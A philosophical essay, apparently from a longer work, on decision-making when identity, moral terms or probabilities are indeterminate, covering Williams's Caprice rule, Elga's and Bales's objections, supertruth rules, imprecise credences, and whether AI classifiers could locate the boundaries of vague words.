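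The argument has weak points. Derek Parfit denied that identity is what matters. If Alpha should instead care about how closely Omega's mind is connected with his own, he can follow a threshold whichever theory of vagueness is true, since such connections come in degrees. Someone can also reject every prize without ignoring Omega's welfare or believing that Omega is someone else. If he judges each act by its worst possible result, he will refuse them all, since −100 is worse than −90. Williams mainly wants to find out what could make inconstancy rational, and does not claim to have proved that Alpha should be inconstant.

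### Caprice and Randomize

Every admissible precisification of "same person" settles whether Alpha is Omega. Alpha knows all the underlying facts, so his credence that he will survive should be 1 on some precisifications and 0 on others. Williams represents Alpha's state of mind by a set containing only these two credences. He adapts the idea from Isaac Levi, who used sets of credences to describe people whose evidence is too poor to support a single number. Levi required any set containing 0 and 1 to contain every number in between as well. Williams drops this requirement, which accounts for most of the practical differences between his view and epistemicism.

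Under the rule Williams calls *Caprice*, a name he takes from Weatherson, an act is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one admissible precisification. Investing is best if Alpha is Omega and refusing is best if he is not, so Alpha may do either. Caprice allows inconstancy but does not require it, since Alpha would never break the rule if he always assumed that he would survive. Williams therefore adds *Randomize*, under which Alpha should choose at random, with the chance of choosing each act equal to the proportion of precisifications on which it is best.

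The two approaches agree about small prizes and part over larger ones:

| Value of the prize | Alpha with credence 0.5 | Alpha following Caprice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | refuse | refuse |
| 15 | refuse | either |
| 100 | invest | either |
| 1,000,000 | invest | either |

The last row is hard to accept, because Alpha may give up an enormous fortune for a party when, it seems, the fortune might have been his. Williams would object to the word "might". He thinks we should evaluate "might" on one precisification at a time, and on those where Alpha is not Omega, what Alpha knows rules out that he is. This fits MacFarlane's observation that "it might be large" sounds odd when we know an apple's exact size. But Williams's view is harder to believe about one's own survival than about the size of an apple.

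Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, holds that exactly one of Alpha's two choices is right, though it is indeterminate which. Anyone who condemned Alpha for investing would have to take a side on a question that has no determinate answer, so Alpha is at least safe from criticism by people who remain neutral. Williams compares this to decriminalisation, which can protect someone from punishment without making what he did legal.

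### Keeping choices consistent

Suppose that Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half his money if he cancels the deal, enough for a mediocre party worth 5. Cancelling gives +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he is not, while keeping the deal gives +100 if he is Omega and −100 if he is not. Cancelling is best if he is not Omega, so Caprice seems to allow it. But if he invests and then cancels, he is worse off by 5 than if he had refused to invest, whether or not he is Omega. If he chose at random with even chances at each step, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

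An epistemicist with a steady credence avoids the problem without any extra rule. At a credence of 0.5, keeping the deal averages 0 and cancelling it averages −45, so she keeps it. Williams has to add a record of past acts, which he models on Shapiro's conversational record. Alpha starts with a list of all admissible precisifications. After each act, he crosses off those on which the act was not permissible, and his next act must be best on one of those that remain. Once he has invested, only precisifications on which he is Omega are left, so he may not cancel.

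The same method applies to someone who walks down a line of men, from tallest to shortest, and says whether each is tall. Suppose there are 99 borderline men and 100 equally weighted places to draw the line. Each time she calls a man tall, she rules out one place. After she has called 90 of them tall, ten places remain, and nine of them make the next man tall, so the chance that she calls him tall is 9 in 10. If she had met him on his own, it would have been 9 in 100. Williams thinks this explains why people feel pressure to repeat their last verdict.

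However, only one walk in ten gets that far without a switch. Whichever end they started from, people following these rules over many walks would call the 91st man tall 9 times in 100, exactly as often as if they had met him on his own. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley found that the order of the cases does change how often people use a word, so the rules need some addition to describe real speakers. Williams also mentions that people who switch tend to take back their last few verdicts, which his model does not predict.

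### Elga's objection

Adam Elga, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, gave Alpha the further option of taking a few extra dollars, worth 1, and deciding in five minutes. Alpha knows that he will then choose at random. If he is Omega, delaying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56. If he is not, it is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94. Investing now is better in one case and refusing now is better in the other, so delaying is not best on any precisification. Caprice therefore forbids it, even though it looks like an obviously good deal, since he keeps both options and gains some money.

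Williams agrees that Alpha should delay. One way to get this result is to ask which complete plan is best on each precisification. If Alpha is Omega, the best plan is to delay and then invest, and if he is not, it is to delay and then refuse. Every best plan begins with delaying, so he should delay. But this method departs from the ordinary way of explaining an action, which is by what the person wants and believes at the time.

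Williams is more attracted to a bolder solution, which he calls *mind-making*, on which people who act on an indeterminate question make up their minds about it. Alpha assumes that he will act rationally in five minutes. On the precisifications where he is Omega, investing is rational, so he is certain that he will invest, and delaying is worth 101. On the others he is certain that he will refuse, and delaying is worth −89. Delaying is now best on all of them. But Alpha must also assume that his past acts were rational, and investing was rational only if he is Omega. So if he has invested, he has to conclude that he is Omega.

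This does not seem to be good reasoning. Alpha knows that he invested at random, so he seems to learn no more about who he is from having invested than he would from tossing a coin. Williams accepts that the new belief is groundless and arbitrary, and he does not want his whole account to depend on it. An epistemicist would call the belief a guess and advise Alpha to keep his old credence.

His rules also forbid Alpha to let a coin decide, even for a bonus of 1. The sums are the same as for delaying, 56 and −94, but with a coin there is no later choice that Alpha could assume he will make rationally. So Alpha may choose at random but may not choose to toss a coin, although each outcome is equally likely either way. Williams finds this intriguing and puzzling. He points out that somebody who makes a choice is bound by it, while a coin toss favours no precisification, so it would not stop Alpha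 from cancelling the deal afterwards.

### Hedging

When we do not know a fact, the right act can be one that is not the best whichever way the fact turns out. In a familiar example that Williams discusses, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, you do not know which, and a flood is coming. If you block the right shaft, everyone lives, and if you block the wrong one, all ten drown. If you do nothing, one drowns. Doing nothing is not the best act in either case, but if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, an average of five drown if you block one, and only one drowns if you do nothing.

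If it were indeterminate where the miners were, Williams's rules would forbid doing nothing. Nobody thinks it is indeterminate where people are now, but Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron hold that the future is indeterminate. If they are right, and the miners will enter one of the shafts in half an hour but you have to act now, the rules would require you to gamble with ten lives. Williams concludes that the future cannot be indeterminate in the sense his rules cover, but one could equally conclude that the rules are wrong.

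He accepts a similar result in medicine. Suppose that a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and doctors can give an expensive treatment that works well, a cheap one that works less well, or none. With invented figures for the benefits minus the costs:

| | Patient alive | Patient dead | Average at credence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | +70 | −30 | 20 |
| Cheap treatment | +60 | −10 | 25 |
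| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An epistemicist with a credence of 0.5 that the patient is alive chooses the cheap treatment, as does a degree theorist who thinks this is half true. But the cheap treatment is not best in either column, so on Williams's view the doctors must choose between the other two. They could avoid this result if they value, say, the patient's remaining capacities rather than life as such. These may be partly intact, so the benefit of treatment would lie between the two columns. As with Parfit and Alpha, the ban on compromise applies only if what people care about is itself indeterminate.

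### Regret

Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, compares choices in indeterminate cases with choices between conflicting values, such as repaying a debt or using the money to help your home village in an emergency. Ruth Chang observed that even when either choice is permissible, we go on wondering whether we did the right thing. Williams thinks indeterminacy leaves the same doubt. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Alpha will get a holiday whatever he does, but he has to decide whether Omega or a third person, Beta, will do forced labour in return. Omega's work would be twice as hard and last twice as long as Beta's. If Alpha is Omega, he ought to choose Omega, who will at least have had the holiday. If he is not, he ought to choose Beta. Williams thinks it is appropriate for Alpha to feel angst whichever he chooses. By contrast, if he could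 save only one of five people and drew lots, he could take comfort in having done as much as he could.

An epistemicist can feel this angst too, and it is easier to say what hers is about, because she believes there is a fact that determines whether she wronged someone. But unlike Williams's Alpha, she can console herself that she made a good bet, whatever the result, if she chose sensibly given her credences.

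### The value of finding out more

Suppose you think you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary, and you now prefer Fred. If you have forgotten what you said, you can ask other guests. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, changes the example so that you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. An epistemicist would say that you still don't know whether you promised, but she would agree that asking the other guests won't help, so both views give the same advice here.

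The two views differ about what an answer would be worth. An epistemicist Alpha with a credence of 0.5 has an expected payoff of 0 if he invests without knowing who Omega is. If an infallible informant told him first, he would invest in one case and refuse in the other, with an average payoff of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−90) = 5. So he should pay up to 5 for the information. If it is indeterminate whether he is Omega, there is no such information to buy. An epistemicist can therefore have a reason her opponent lacks to put off a decision, if she thinks that somebody who knew far more about how people use words could work out the answer.

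Someone who denies that there is an answer may still have reason to inquire. Dorr argues in *Vagueness Without Ignorance* that knowing more would not end our hesitation, but this point applies best to familiar borderline cases. In unforeseen cases we often don't know whether there is an answer, so it can be worth looking for considerations that might settle the matter, as the seahorses might for "mother".

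### Do any rules apply?

Williams (2012), in *Indeterminacy and normative silence*, asks why people react to indeterminacy so differently, and why philosophers cannot agree on the proper reaction even to ordinary borderline cases. Building on work by Tim Maudlin, he suggests that indeterminate matters share a "normative silence" about truth. We ought to believe what is true and not what is false, but no general rule tells us what to believe when a matter is indeterminate. If so, it is no surprise that people disagree.

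Matti Eklund replied in 2013 that Williams's claim has two readings. On the first, it is the same as a familiar view that Williams rejects, that "indeterminacy" is a label for several different kinds of thing. On the second, it is radical, but Williams's arguments don't adequately support it. Paganini objects in *Normative Rules for Indeterminacy* that human rationality and philosophical inquiry need general rules about what to believe in indeterminate cases.

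If no rule tells Alpha what to believe about his survival, much of the practical difference between the views would also disappear. A credence of 0.5 seems as acceptable as 0 or 1, and he may reason as an epistemicist would. Williams (2011) argued against compromise by assuming the opposite, that we ought to believe what is true even when it is indeterminate what that is. On that assumption, half belief is wrong on every precisification. So whether Alpha may hedge depends on whether the ordinary rules of belief still apply to him, and a theory of vagueness does not settle that by itself.

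Mosdell (2020), in *When to think like an epistemicist*, offers what he calls a "backhanded" defence of epistemicism, arguing that its formal commitments, such as a sharp boundary between bald men and the rest, come from good practical reasoning and not from metaphysical necessity. If he is right, some problems call for epistemicist assumptions whether or not there are hidden boundaries. The doctors' problem might be one example, since treating the patient's condition as an unknown fact lets them compare how bad different mistakes would be. But this gives them no reason to believe that there is such a fact, and it does not explain why their credence should be 0.5 and not 0.1, at which they would not treat the patient.

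Hedging could matter for the two mothers as well. Suppose a will leaves a house to "the child's mother". An executor who thinks one of the women is the mother, but cannot know which, might sell the house and give each of them half, to make sure the right woman gets something. But if it is indeterminate which woman is the mother, and every admissible precisification gives the child exactly one, then half the money goes to the wrong person on every precisification. Under Williams's rules, the executor should instead choose one woman at random and give her everything. Most people would probably think it fairer to divide the money. Williams can allow this if fairness to two people with equally good claims has enough value of its own to make dividing the money best on every precisification. Rules can also provide for borderline cases in advance. As Williams points out, a moral code might include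 a rule that borderline promises are not binding, and a will could likewise specify what should happen if it is unclear who the mother is.

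## Acting only on what every admissible reading recommends

The executor of the will could choose at random because each woman is the mother on some admissible reading of "mother". A more cautious supervaluationist would act only on what is supertrue, meaning true on every admissible reading. The resulting rule is to reject an option if another is better on every admissible reading of the words that describe what is at stake. It does not require credences or gambling.

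### Three readings of "harm"

Suppose that parents want to spare their sick daughter as much harm as possible. "Harm" might mean pain, lasting damage to her health, or being treated against her wishes. The parents can choose an operation that she has begged them to refuse (A), a drug that she accepts (B), or a weaker drug that she likes slightly less (C). Higher scores are better:

| | Pain | Damage | Wishes | Average | Worst score |
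|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| B: drug | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: weaker drug | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B is better than C on every reading, so the parents should reject C. But A is better than B on two readings and worse on the third, so the rule doesn't settle the choice between them. The parents will choose A if they give the readings equal weight, and B if they judge each option by its worst score.

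Averages and worst scores nearly always produce an answer, but they need more information than the supertruth rule. An average assumes that a point for pain is worth the same as a point for wishes. Doubling all the scores for wishes would keep the options in the same order on that reading, but it would raise B's average to 8, above A's. The average also depends on how we count the readings. If we split "wishes" into what the girl wants now and what she will want next year, with the same scores for both, A's average falls to 5 and B again has the higher average. The supertruth rule uses only the order of the options on each reading, so neither change affects it.

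Now suppose somebody proposes a fourth reading, on which harm includes disruption to the girl's daily life. The operation (A) scores 0 because it means weeks in hospital, the drug (B) scores 6, and the weaker drug (C) scores 7 because it requires fewer visits to a clinic. C is now better than B on one reading, so the rule no longer excludes any option. The averages are 5 for A, 6 for B and 5.5 for C, so weighting the readings equally now favours B, as comparing the worst scores already did.

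So the parents were right to reject C only if disruption is not a kind of harm, and the rule doesn't settle whether it is. In general, adding a reading can remove verdicts but never create them. If the executor counted the midwife rule as an admissible reading of "mother", he could not even exclude giving the house to the midwife. Somebody who wants the weaker drug therefore needs only one reading that favours it, and somebody who wants a firm answer has a motive to leave readings out. List and colleagues' theorem supports combining precisifications by unanimity, but it takes the set of precisifications as given, so it doesn't help decide which readings to include. Because "admissible" is itself vague, it may be unclear whether a proposed reading belongs in the set.

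The rule faces a further difficulty if the parents can also choose a smaller operation (D) that scores 9, 9 and 5 on the original readings. A is better than D on the pain and damage readings, and B is better on the wishes reading. It is therefore supertrue that some option is better than D, but no particular option is supertruly better, just as no particular man is supertruly the last tall one. The rule as stated does not exclude D, since no single alternative beats it on every reading. Williams's Caprice, which allows only options that are best on at least one reading, does exclude it, although D has the highest average score (7.67) and most parents would probably want it.

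### When it is indeterminate what one ought to do

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams asks what guidance we can give people in such cases, and describes three kinds.

One option is to treat the case as ordinary uncertainty. Epistemicist parents would think that one reading of "harm" is correct and weigh the readings by their credences. They would still have to decide whether they are uncertain about a fact or about what is valuable. Williams thinks that only uncertainty about facts should affect what we ought to do. Suppose an outcome is a borderline case of having some feature, and is worth 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it does not. If the uncertainty is about a fact, someone with a credence of 0.5 that it has the feature should prefer an outcome certain to be worth 0.8. If the uncertainty is about value, the borderline outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and she cannot know whether to prefer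 it to the certain one.

Williams also doubts that Williamson's explanation of our ignorance works for moral words. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet whose inhabitants use "permissible" for acts that conform to Kant's categorical imperative, while we use it for acts with good enough consequences. We would seem to disagree with them about what is permissible, rather than mean something different by the word. If "permissible" keeps its meaning through such a large change in use, it presumably keeps it through small ones too, but Williamson's account requires small changes in use to change the meaning. Williams therefore thinks that those who favour ordinary uncertainty should instead follow Barnes and Cameron, who locate the indeterminacy in the world itself. This avoids the problem about meaning, but it is strange to think that the world itself leaves unsettled what counts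 as "harm".

The guidance could instead come from a nonclassical theory of truth. Williams imagines a bowerbird for which the value of an outcome is the number of blue things in it. It can peck to the right and get one more blue thing, or peck to the left and get two things that are borderline blue. Pecking left is better if those two things are blue and worse if they are not, so the supertruth rule gives no verdict. But suppose we count only the things of which it is *true* that they are blue:

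- If borderline statements are neither true nor false, the two borderline things add nothing, and the bird should peck right.
- If borderline statements are both true and false, the two things add 2, and it should peck left.
- If truth comes in degrees, two things that are blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, so it should peck left. If they are blue to degree 0.4 they add 0.8, and it should peck right.

Whoever writes a rule can sometimes prevent a borderline case from making the right action indeterminate. This works only for people who think that "it is blue" and "it is true that it is blue" are not always equivalent, and it doesn't help much when the difficulty is how to weigh different values against each other.

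Other cases are harder for some of these theories. Suppose you have promised the bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Clearly you should give it the spoon. But Williams argues that theorists who accept truth-value gaps, or statements that are both true and false, can give usable advice only if they allow every option whose permissibility is indeterminate. He argues that it is then unclear why they should forbid the fork. A degree theorist can tell you to do whatever is permissible to the highest degree, which means choosing the spoon over the fork and the fork over a red knife. Williams thinks this is the best of the nonclassical answers, but admits that the same advice fails for ordinary uncertainty, where it would tell you not to leave both mine shafts open because that is certainly not the best act.

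Williams's own theory, on which people make up their minds about the indeterminate question, belongs to the third kind. It permits any option that is not determinately impermissible. This allows both the spoon and the fork, but he adds that a good person will choose the spoon, because giving the fork is an unreliable way to keep a promise. This is sensible, but it means that his theory of permissibility does not by itself exclude a plainly worse choice.

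The supertruth rule has the same gap. If the fork counts as blue, giving it is as good as giving the spoon, so the spoon is not better on *every* reading. We can close the gap by rejecting an option if another is at least as good on every reading and better on at least one.

### Bales's counterexample

Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, calls an option that fails this revised test "indeterminacy-dominated" and uses the test against two existing answers. One, which he attributes to Rinard, is that there is no fact about whether you should choose an option whose permissibility is indeterminate. The other, Williams's, is that you may choose any such option if nothing is determinately permissible.

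In Bales's example, Alice is about to enter van Inwagen's Cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, After-Alice, will be Alice. Alice wants money for herself. She hates her brother Bob and would like him to stay poor, but if she is there to watch him receive money, she feels a family duty and values it as much as money of her own. She has three options:

- *Wealth*: After-Alice gets 20,000 dollars.
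- *Pittance*: After-Alice gets 1 dollar.
- *Generous*: After-Alice watches Bob receive 100,000 dollars.

If After-Alice is Alice, Generous is best, then Wealth, then Pittance. If she is not, Wealth and Pittance are equally good, since Alice does not care how much money strangers have, and Generous is worst. Each option is best or tied for best on exactly one reading. Williams's principle therefore allows Pittance, and on the view Bales attributes to Rinard there is no fact about whether Alice should choose it. But Pittance would be an absurd choice, because Wealth is never worse and might be much better.

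This seems decisive against Williams's principle as Bales states it. Bales acknowledges that a defender of the view that there is no fact could say we merely find dominated options less attractive, but that seems too weak for Pittance.

Bales does not settle whether compromises like the smaller operation are permissible. If we think that a determinately impermissible option is never worth choosing, he suggests allowing only options that are best on some reading and not dominated. If we want to allow hedging, we could accept every option that is not dominated, but that is too generous. Bertha will enter the Cabinet next week. She can have 100 dollars now (Before), have 1,000 dollars paid to After-Bertha next week (After), or have 50.01 dollars paid to each (Both). Both gives her two cents more than Before if After-Bertha is Bertha, but 49.99 dollars less if not. Nothing dominates Both, so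 this rule would allow it, but it is a silly compromise. Bales therefore suggests adding up each option's value on all the readings. The totals are 200 for Before, 150.03 for Both and 1,000 for After, so Bertha should choose After.

Adding up the values brings back the need for weights. Bales allows that a reading on which After-Alice is Alice might deserve more weight if the two are very similar than if they are not. But Bertha can exclude Both without choosing weights, because however she weights the two readings, either Before or After does better than Both. The smaller operation, by contrast, does best on equal weights. So we could keep every option that is best on some weighting that gives each reading at least a little weight. This test also excludes Pittance, and it doesn't require comparing points on one reading with points on another, because changing a reading's scale has the same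 effect as changing its weight. The test is close to what we get from Williams's approach if we restore the in-between credences that Levi required and Williams dropped. It still depends on the set of readings.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

When the rule gives no verdict between two options, we might conclude that they are equally good. The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that they are not. Williams discusses a case of Schoenfield's in which you can take a box of goods to an arts charity or to a charity for homeless people. He supposes that the box would do 20 units of good for the arts or 25 units of good for homeless people, and that there is no exact rate of exchange between the two. The arts could deserve any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to the relief of suffering:

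| | Arts weight 0.4 | Arts weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arts charity | 8 | 12 |
| Arts charity, slightly improved | 9 | 13 |
| Homeless charity | 15 | 10 |

Neither donation seems better than the other. If they were equal, a small improvement to the arts donation, here worth 1, would make it better. But the improved arts donation still does not seem better, so the two were not equal. It seems to follow that neither donation is better than the other and that they are not equal. Ruth Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

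Supervaluationists can accept part of this. On every weighting, one donation is better or they are equal, so it is supertrue that one of the three relations holds. But no one relation holds on every weighting, so none of the three specific claims is supertrue. If the argument's premises have the form "it is *not true* that the arts donation is better", they are correct, and it follows that none of the three claims is true. If they have the form "the arts donation is *not better*", they are neither true nor false, and the argument does not establish its conclusion. Whether the donations count as comparable depends on which version we mean.

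On the epistemicist view, exactly one weight is correct. With these figures, the two donations are equally good if the arts deserve a weight of 0.556, or 0.533 after the improvement. If the correct weight is 0.54, the improvement makes the arts donation the better one, although nobody could know it. So the argument fails on this view, because our ignorance of the ranking doesn't show that there is no ranking.

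One could still combine epistemicism with a hidden zone in which things cannot be compared, but some epistemicists have given two arguments against this. Both consider a series of ever better arts donations. If one is exactly as good as the homeless donation, every better one is better than the homeless donation and every worse one is worse, which leaves no room for the zone. If none is exactly as good, the answer to "are they equal?" is always no, and we should be able to know this, yet we seem to be unsure.

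The other argument starts from the principle that something creative is more creative than something that is not. Suppose a painter is just creative enough to count as creative and a musician just falls short. Then the painter is more creative than the musician, though nobody can tell, so some pairs inside the supposed zone are comparable. The principle is plausible for "creative" but easier to dispute for value. Johan Gustafsson, for example, has defended a view on which some good lives are not better than certain lives that are neither good, bad nor neutral.

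The argument about creativity works whether or not hard comparisons are borderline cases, so if epistemicism is true, it also counts against Chang's fourth relation. But the epistemicist's answer to the small-improvement argument does assume that they are borderline cases, which Chang denies. She imagines Jack, who has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald" and comes to Herbert, a borderline case. Jack can toss a coin and forget about it, whereas tossing a coin between conflicting values seems callous. Williams replies that nothing depends on where Jack puts Herbert, and that a coin toss seems just as callous when it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha and somebody has to do forced labour as a result. The reply is good because Chang's example changes both the kind of question and how much is at stake.

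The views also lead to different choices. If an epistemicist spreads her credence evenly over the possible weights, the average values are 10 for the arts charity, 11 for its improved version and 12.5 for the homeless charity, so she should choose the homeless charity. She would be free to choose either only if the averages were exactly equal, and then one more penny would decide the matter. Chang thinks that people torn between conflicting values may choose either, and that a penny makes no difference. The supertruth rule gives the same result, but only by allowing a bad sequence of choices. It lets you swap the improved arts donation for the homeless donation, and then swap that for the original arts donation, which is worse than the improved one on every weighting. Chang avoids this by holding that your first choice binds you later, and a supervaluationist can avoid it by applying the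 rule to whole sequences of choices.

### Sets of credences

People can also be unable to settle on one credence about an ordinary factual question, such as whether global temperatures will have risen by four degrees by 2080. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a model in which a set of probability functions represents your beliefs, like a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. The parallel to the supertruth rule is *maximality*, under which you prefer one option to another if and only if it has a higher expected value according to every function in the set. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, tentatively traces maximality to Amartya Sen's work in 1970.

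One reason to use such sets is a problem that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. If the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, maximality permits either bet in each pair, so it allows the usual choices but does not recommend them. The worst-case rule does recommend them, because the minimum probability of winning is 1/3 for red versus 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" versus 1/3 for "red or yellow".

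Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues from a series of bets that perfectly rational people always have exact credences. Suppose your credences in rain tomorrow range from 0.2 to 0.8. Somebody offers you a bet that wins £6 if it rains and loses £4 if it does not, and then a second bet that wins £6 if it does not rain and loses £4 if it does. Each bet has a positive expected value on some of your credences and a negative one on others, so maximality allows you to refuse both. But accepting both would earn you £2 whatever the weather. Somebody with a single credence never refuses both, because she refuses the first only if her credence in rain is 0.4 or less, and the second only if it is 0.6 or more.

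Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) answers Elga with supervaluationism. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every probability function in the set, determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none, and otherwise its permissibility is indeterminate. The permissibility of each refusal is indeterminate, but on every function at least one of them is a mistake, so refusing both is determinately wrong. This explains why refusing both is wrong, but someone who has refused the first bet may still want to know whether she must accept the second.

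Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his conclusion. According to *A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making* (2021), Seamus Bradley has shown that some theories that solve Elga's problem undermine a central reason for using sets of credences. The paper proposes a change to the supervaluationist rule that is meant to meet both challenges.

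Another complaint is that maximality permits too much. In 2020 Andreas Mogensen compared giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives may affect population growth, which affects resources, wild animals and new technology in ways that nobody can weigh up. If all these effects count, some reasonable credences favour one charity and others favour the other, so maximality permits giving to either. This could be a reason to reject maximality, or to choose between charities on grounds other than their total effects.

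Like the set of readings, the set of credences needs boundaries. Maximality would require you to refuse the first bet if your credences in rain ran from 0.2 to 0.39, but not if they ran from 0.2 to 0.41, and you could hardly say which range is yours. As with the doorman's categories, Rinard thinks we can avoid such boundaries only by being less specific.

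## What the views imply for an AI system asked to classify hard cases

A doorman or an executor knows only a tiny part of how other people use the words in his instructions. An AI system can process far more examples of how people use words than anyone could read in a lifetime. If use fixes where "tall" begins, perhaps such a system could find the boundary that epistemicists say nobody can know.

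Williamson considered a similar idea in 1994, in a passage that Kerr and Scharp quote in *The End of Vagueness* (2022). He left open whether "a being with cognitive powers greater than any we can imagine" might know that someone is thin when the case is borderline for us. He thought that epistemicism gives no particular reason to answer yes or no, and that the abilities of creatures outside the speech community were irrelevant. Kerr and Scharp answer that machines have since extended what *we* can know. A chatbot is hardly outside the speech community anyway, since it learned the language from what people wrote, and people talk to it every day.

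### Would more data reveal the boundary?

Kerr and Scharp take "nobody can know" to mean that knowing is technologically impossible, as it is for people to travel to another solar system. What is impossible in this sense can become possible. Companies like Google and Facebook now record a great deal of what people say and do, and they have software that can analyse it. Kerr and Scharp argue that this undermines Williamson's case, in which they find four grounds:

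1. Nobody can survey all the ways in which people use a word.
2. People could easily have used it slightly differently, and its meaning would then have been different (semantic plasticity).
3. Nobody knows how use fixes meaning.
4. Use contains mistakes, and nobody can separate them all from correct use.

More data would help with the first. If speakers' thresholds for "tall" varied as they do in Égré's model, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, asking 10,000 people for their thresholds would usually be enough to estimate the average to within a millimetre, and a large company could ask many more. Records of past remarks do not show what people would say about new cases, but a company can ask them about those too.

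The third ground is much harder to remove. In the same model, half of speakers count a man of 180 cm as tall, and 95% count a man of 188.2 cm as tall. Data can locate both heights precisely without showing that either is the boundary. Williamson denies that the boundary falls where a majority agrees or where everyone agrees, and says of meaning and use that "there is no algorithm for calculating the former from the latter".

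Kerr and Scharp reply that linguists already know how meaning depends on use. Linguists test their theories mainly against speakers' judgements about which sentences contradict each other, mean the same or follow from one another. For example, anyone who accepts "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" also accepts "he buttered the bread in the kitchen", and Donald Davidson's theory explains why by treating such sentences as being about events. But these judgements do not locate the boundary of "tall", since "anyone taller than a tall man is tall" is true wherever the line falls. Kerr and Scharp foresee this objection and point out that the theories assign exact extensions to words. Some do, but a theory can define "tall" as "having a height above *t*" without specifying *t*.

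Kerr and Scharp also use linguistics against the second ground. They say that to change what a word means, speakers would have to change something basic, such as by coming to accept "Heather broke the window" but not "the window broke". This makes meaning more stable, but only by leaving out how people classify particular men, which is the evidence that could help place a cutoff. They do count broad patterns of classification as relevant, but a broad pattern fits many cutoffs.

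Suppose a system calculated the boundary of "tall" from the records by the correct method. If people had used the word a little differently, the records would have been different, and the system's answer would have moved with the boundary. So its judgement could not easily have been false in the way Williamson describes, and the second ground would disappear along with the first and third.

The fourth ground is partly a matter of data. If a system knows each man's height, it can ignore remarks by people who misjudged it. But if two people both know that a man is 180 cm and disagree about whether he is tall, the system can't ignore the mistaken remark unless it already knows which of them is right.

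Williamson's case therefore depends mostly on the third ground. He doesn't prove that the method is undiscoverable, and Kerr and Scharp are right that an epistemicist who says "nobody will ever know" needs a proof. But they haven't described the method either, and collecting more data doesn't reveal it.

### Technological epistemicism

An epistemicist could accept the argument and conclude that vagueness is coming to an end. Kerr and Scharp prefer to say that epistemicism is false and that a weaker view, *technological epistemicism*, may be true. On this view, vague words have sharp boundaries and vagueness is our ignorance of them, but better data and methods can reduce that ignorance. The strongest form of the view is that we, or intelligent beings like us, will eventually eliminate every borderline case. Kerr and Scharp do not claim to know whether this will happen.

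A thought experiment from 2022 involves an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. You point your phone at a wall, ask whether it is mauve, and learn that it is lavender. A chatbot will now answer the same question about a photograph, but its answer does not show that it has found a boundary. It may have learned only what people tend to say.

Their real example has the same difficulty. Botanists at an arboretum in Nanjing labelled a collection of plants, and researchers have used such collections to train programs that identify plants better than many experts. Kerr and Scharp suppose that a plant is an orchid, although experts who know its genetics and biochemistry can't tell that it is. A program trained on the experts' earlier labels classifies it as an orchid, and Kerr and Scharp say that the word "orchid" has become less vague. But if the experts know everything about the plant and still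 can't say, it is unclear what shows that the program is right. If the plant's ancestry settles the question, the experts were ignorant about the plant rather than the word. Kerr and Scharp acknowledge that if a botanist had wrongly labelled an orchid, the program would have made the same mistake.

One view is that there are several kinds of vagueness. A thing may be red although nobody can yet show it, because nobody has analysed enough of our use of "red". Our use may leave it open whether a second thing is red, and for a third, the world itself may be indeterminate. This view seems sensible, but an AI system would have to tell the first kind of case from the second, which would be hard because people would hesitate and disagree about both.

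Kerr and Scharp also think that people will not believe what a system says about the boundaries of their words unless it can explain its answers. They discuss SHAP, a method that measures how much each input contributed to a particular output. If a system classified a plant, SHAP might show that the narrowness of the leaves mattered most. Such explanations are useful for finding mistakes. But suppose a system named the woman who gave birth as the mother, and SHAP showed that giving birth contributed more to this answer than providing the egg. We would still not know how much weight birth should have.

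### What a classifier leaves open

An image classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a definition. For each new picture it produces a raw score for every category, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It normally applies the label with the highest probability. Égré finds vagueness in near ties, in low scores for every category, and in the threshold for applying a label, since someone may have to choose how high the probability must be.

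Low probabilities for every category are an unreliable sign of an unforeseen case. With only two categories, one of them always gets at least 0.5. The usual formula for turning raw scores into probabilities also depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 1 and −2 give the same probabilities as scores of −8 and −11, about 0.95 and 0.05. If the second pair is low because a picture resembles neither category, the probabilities do not show it.

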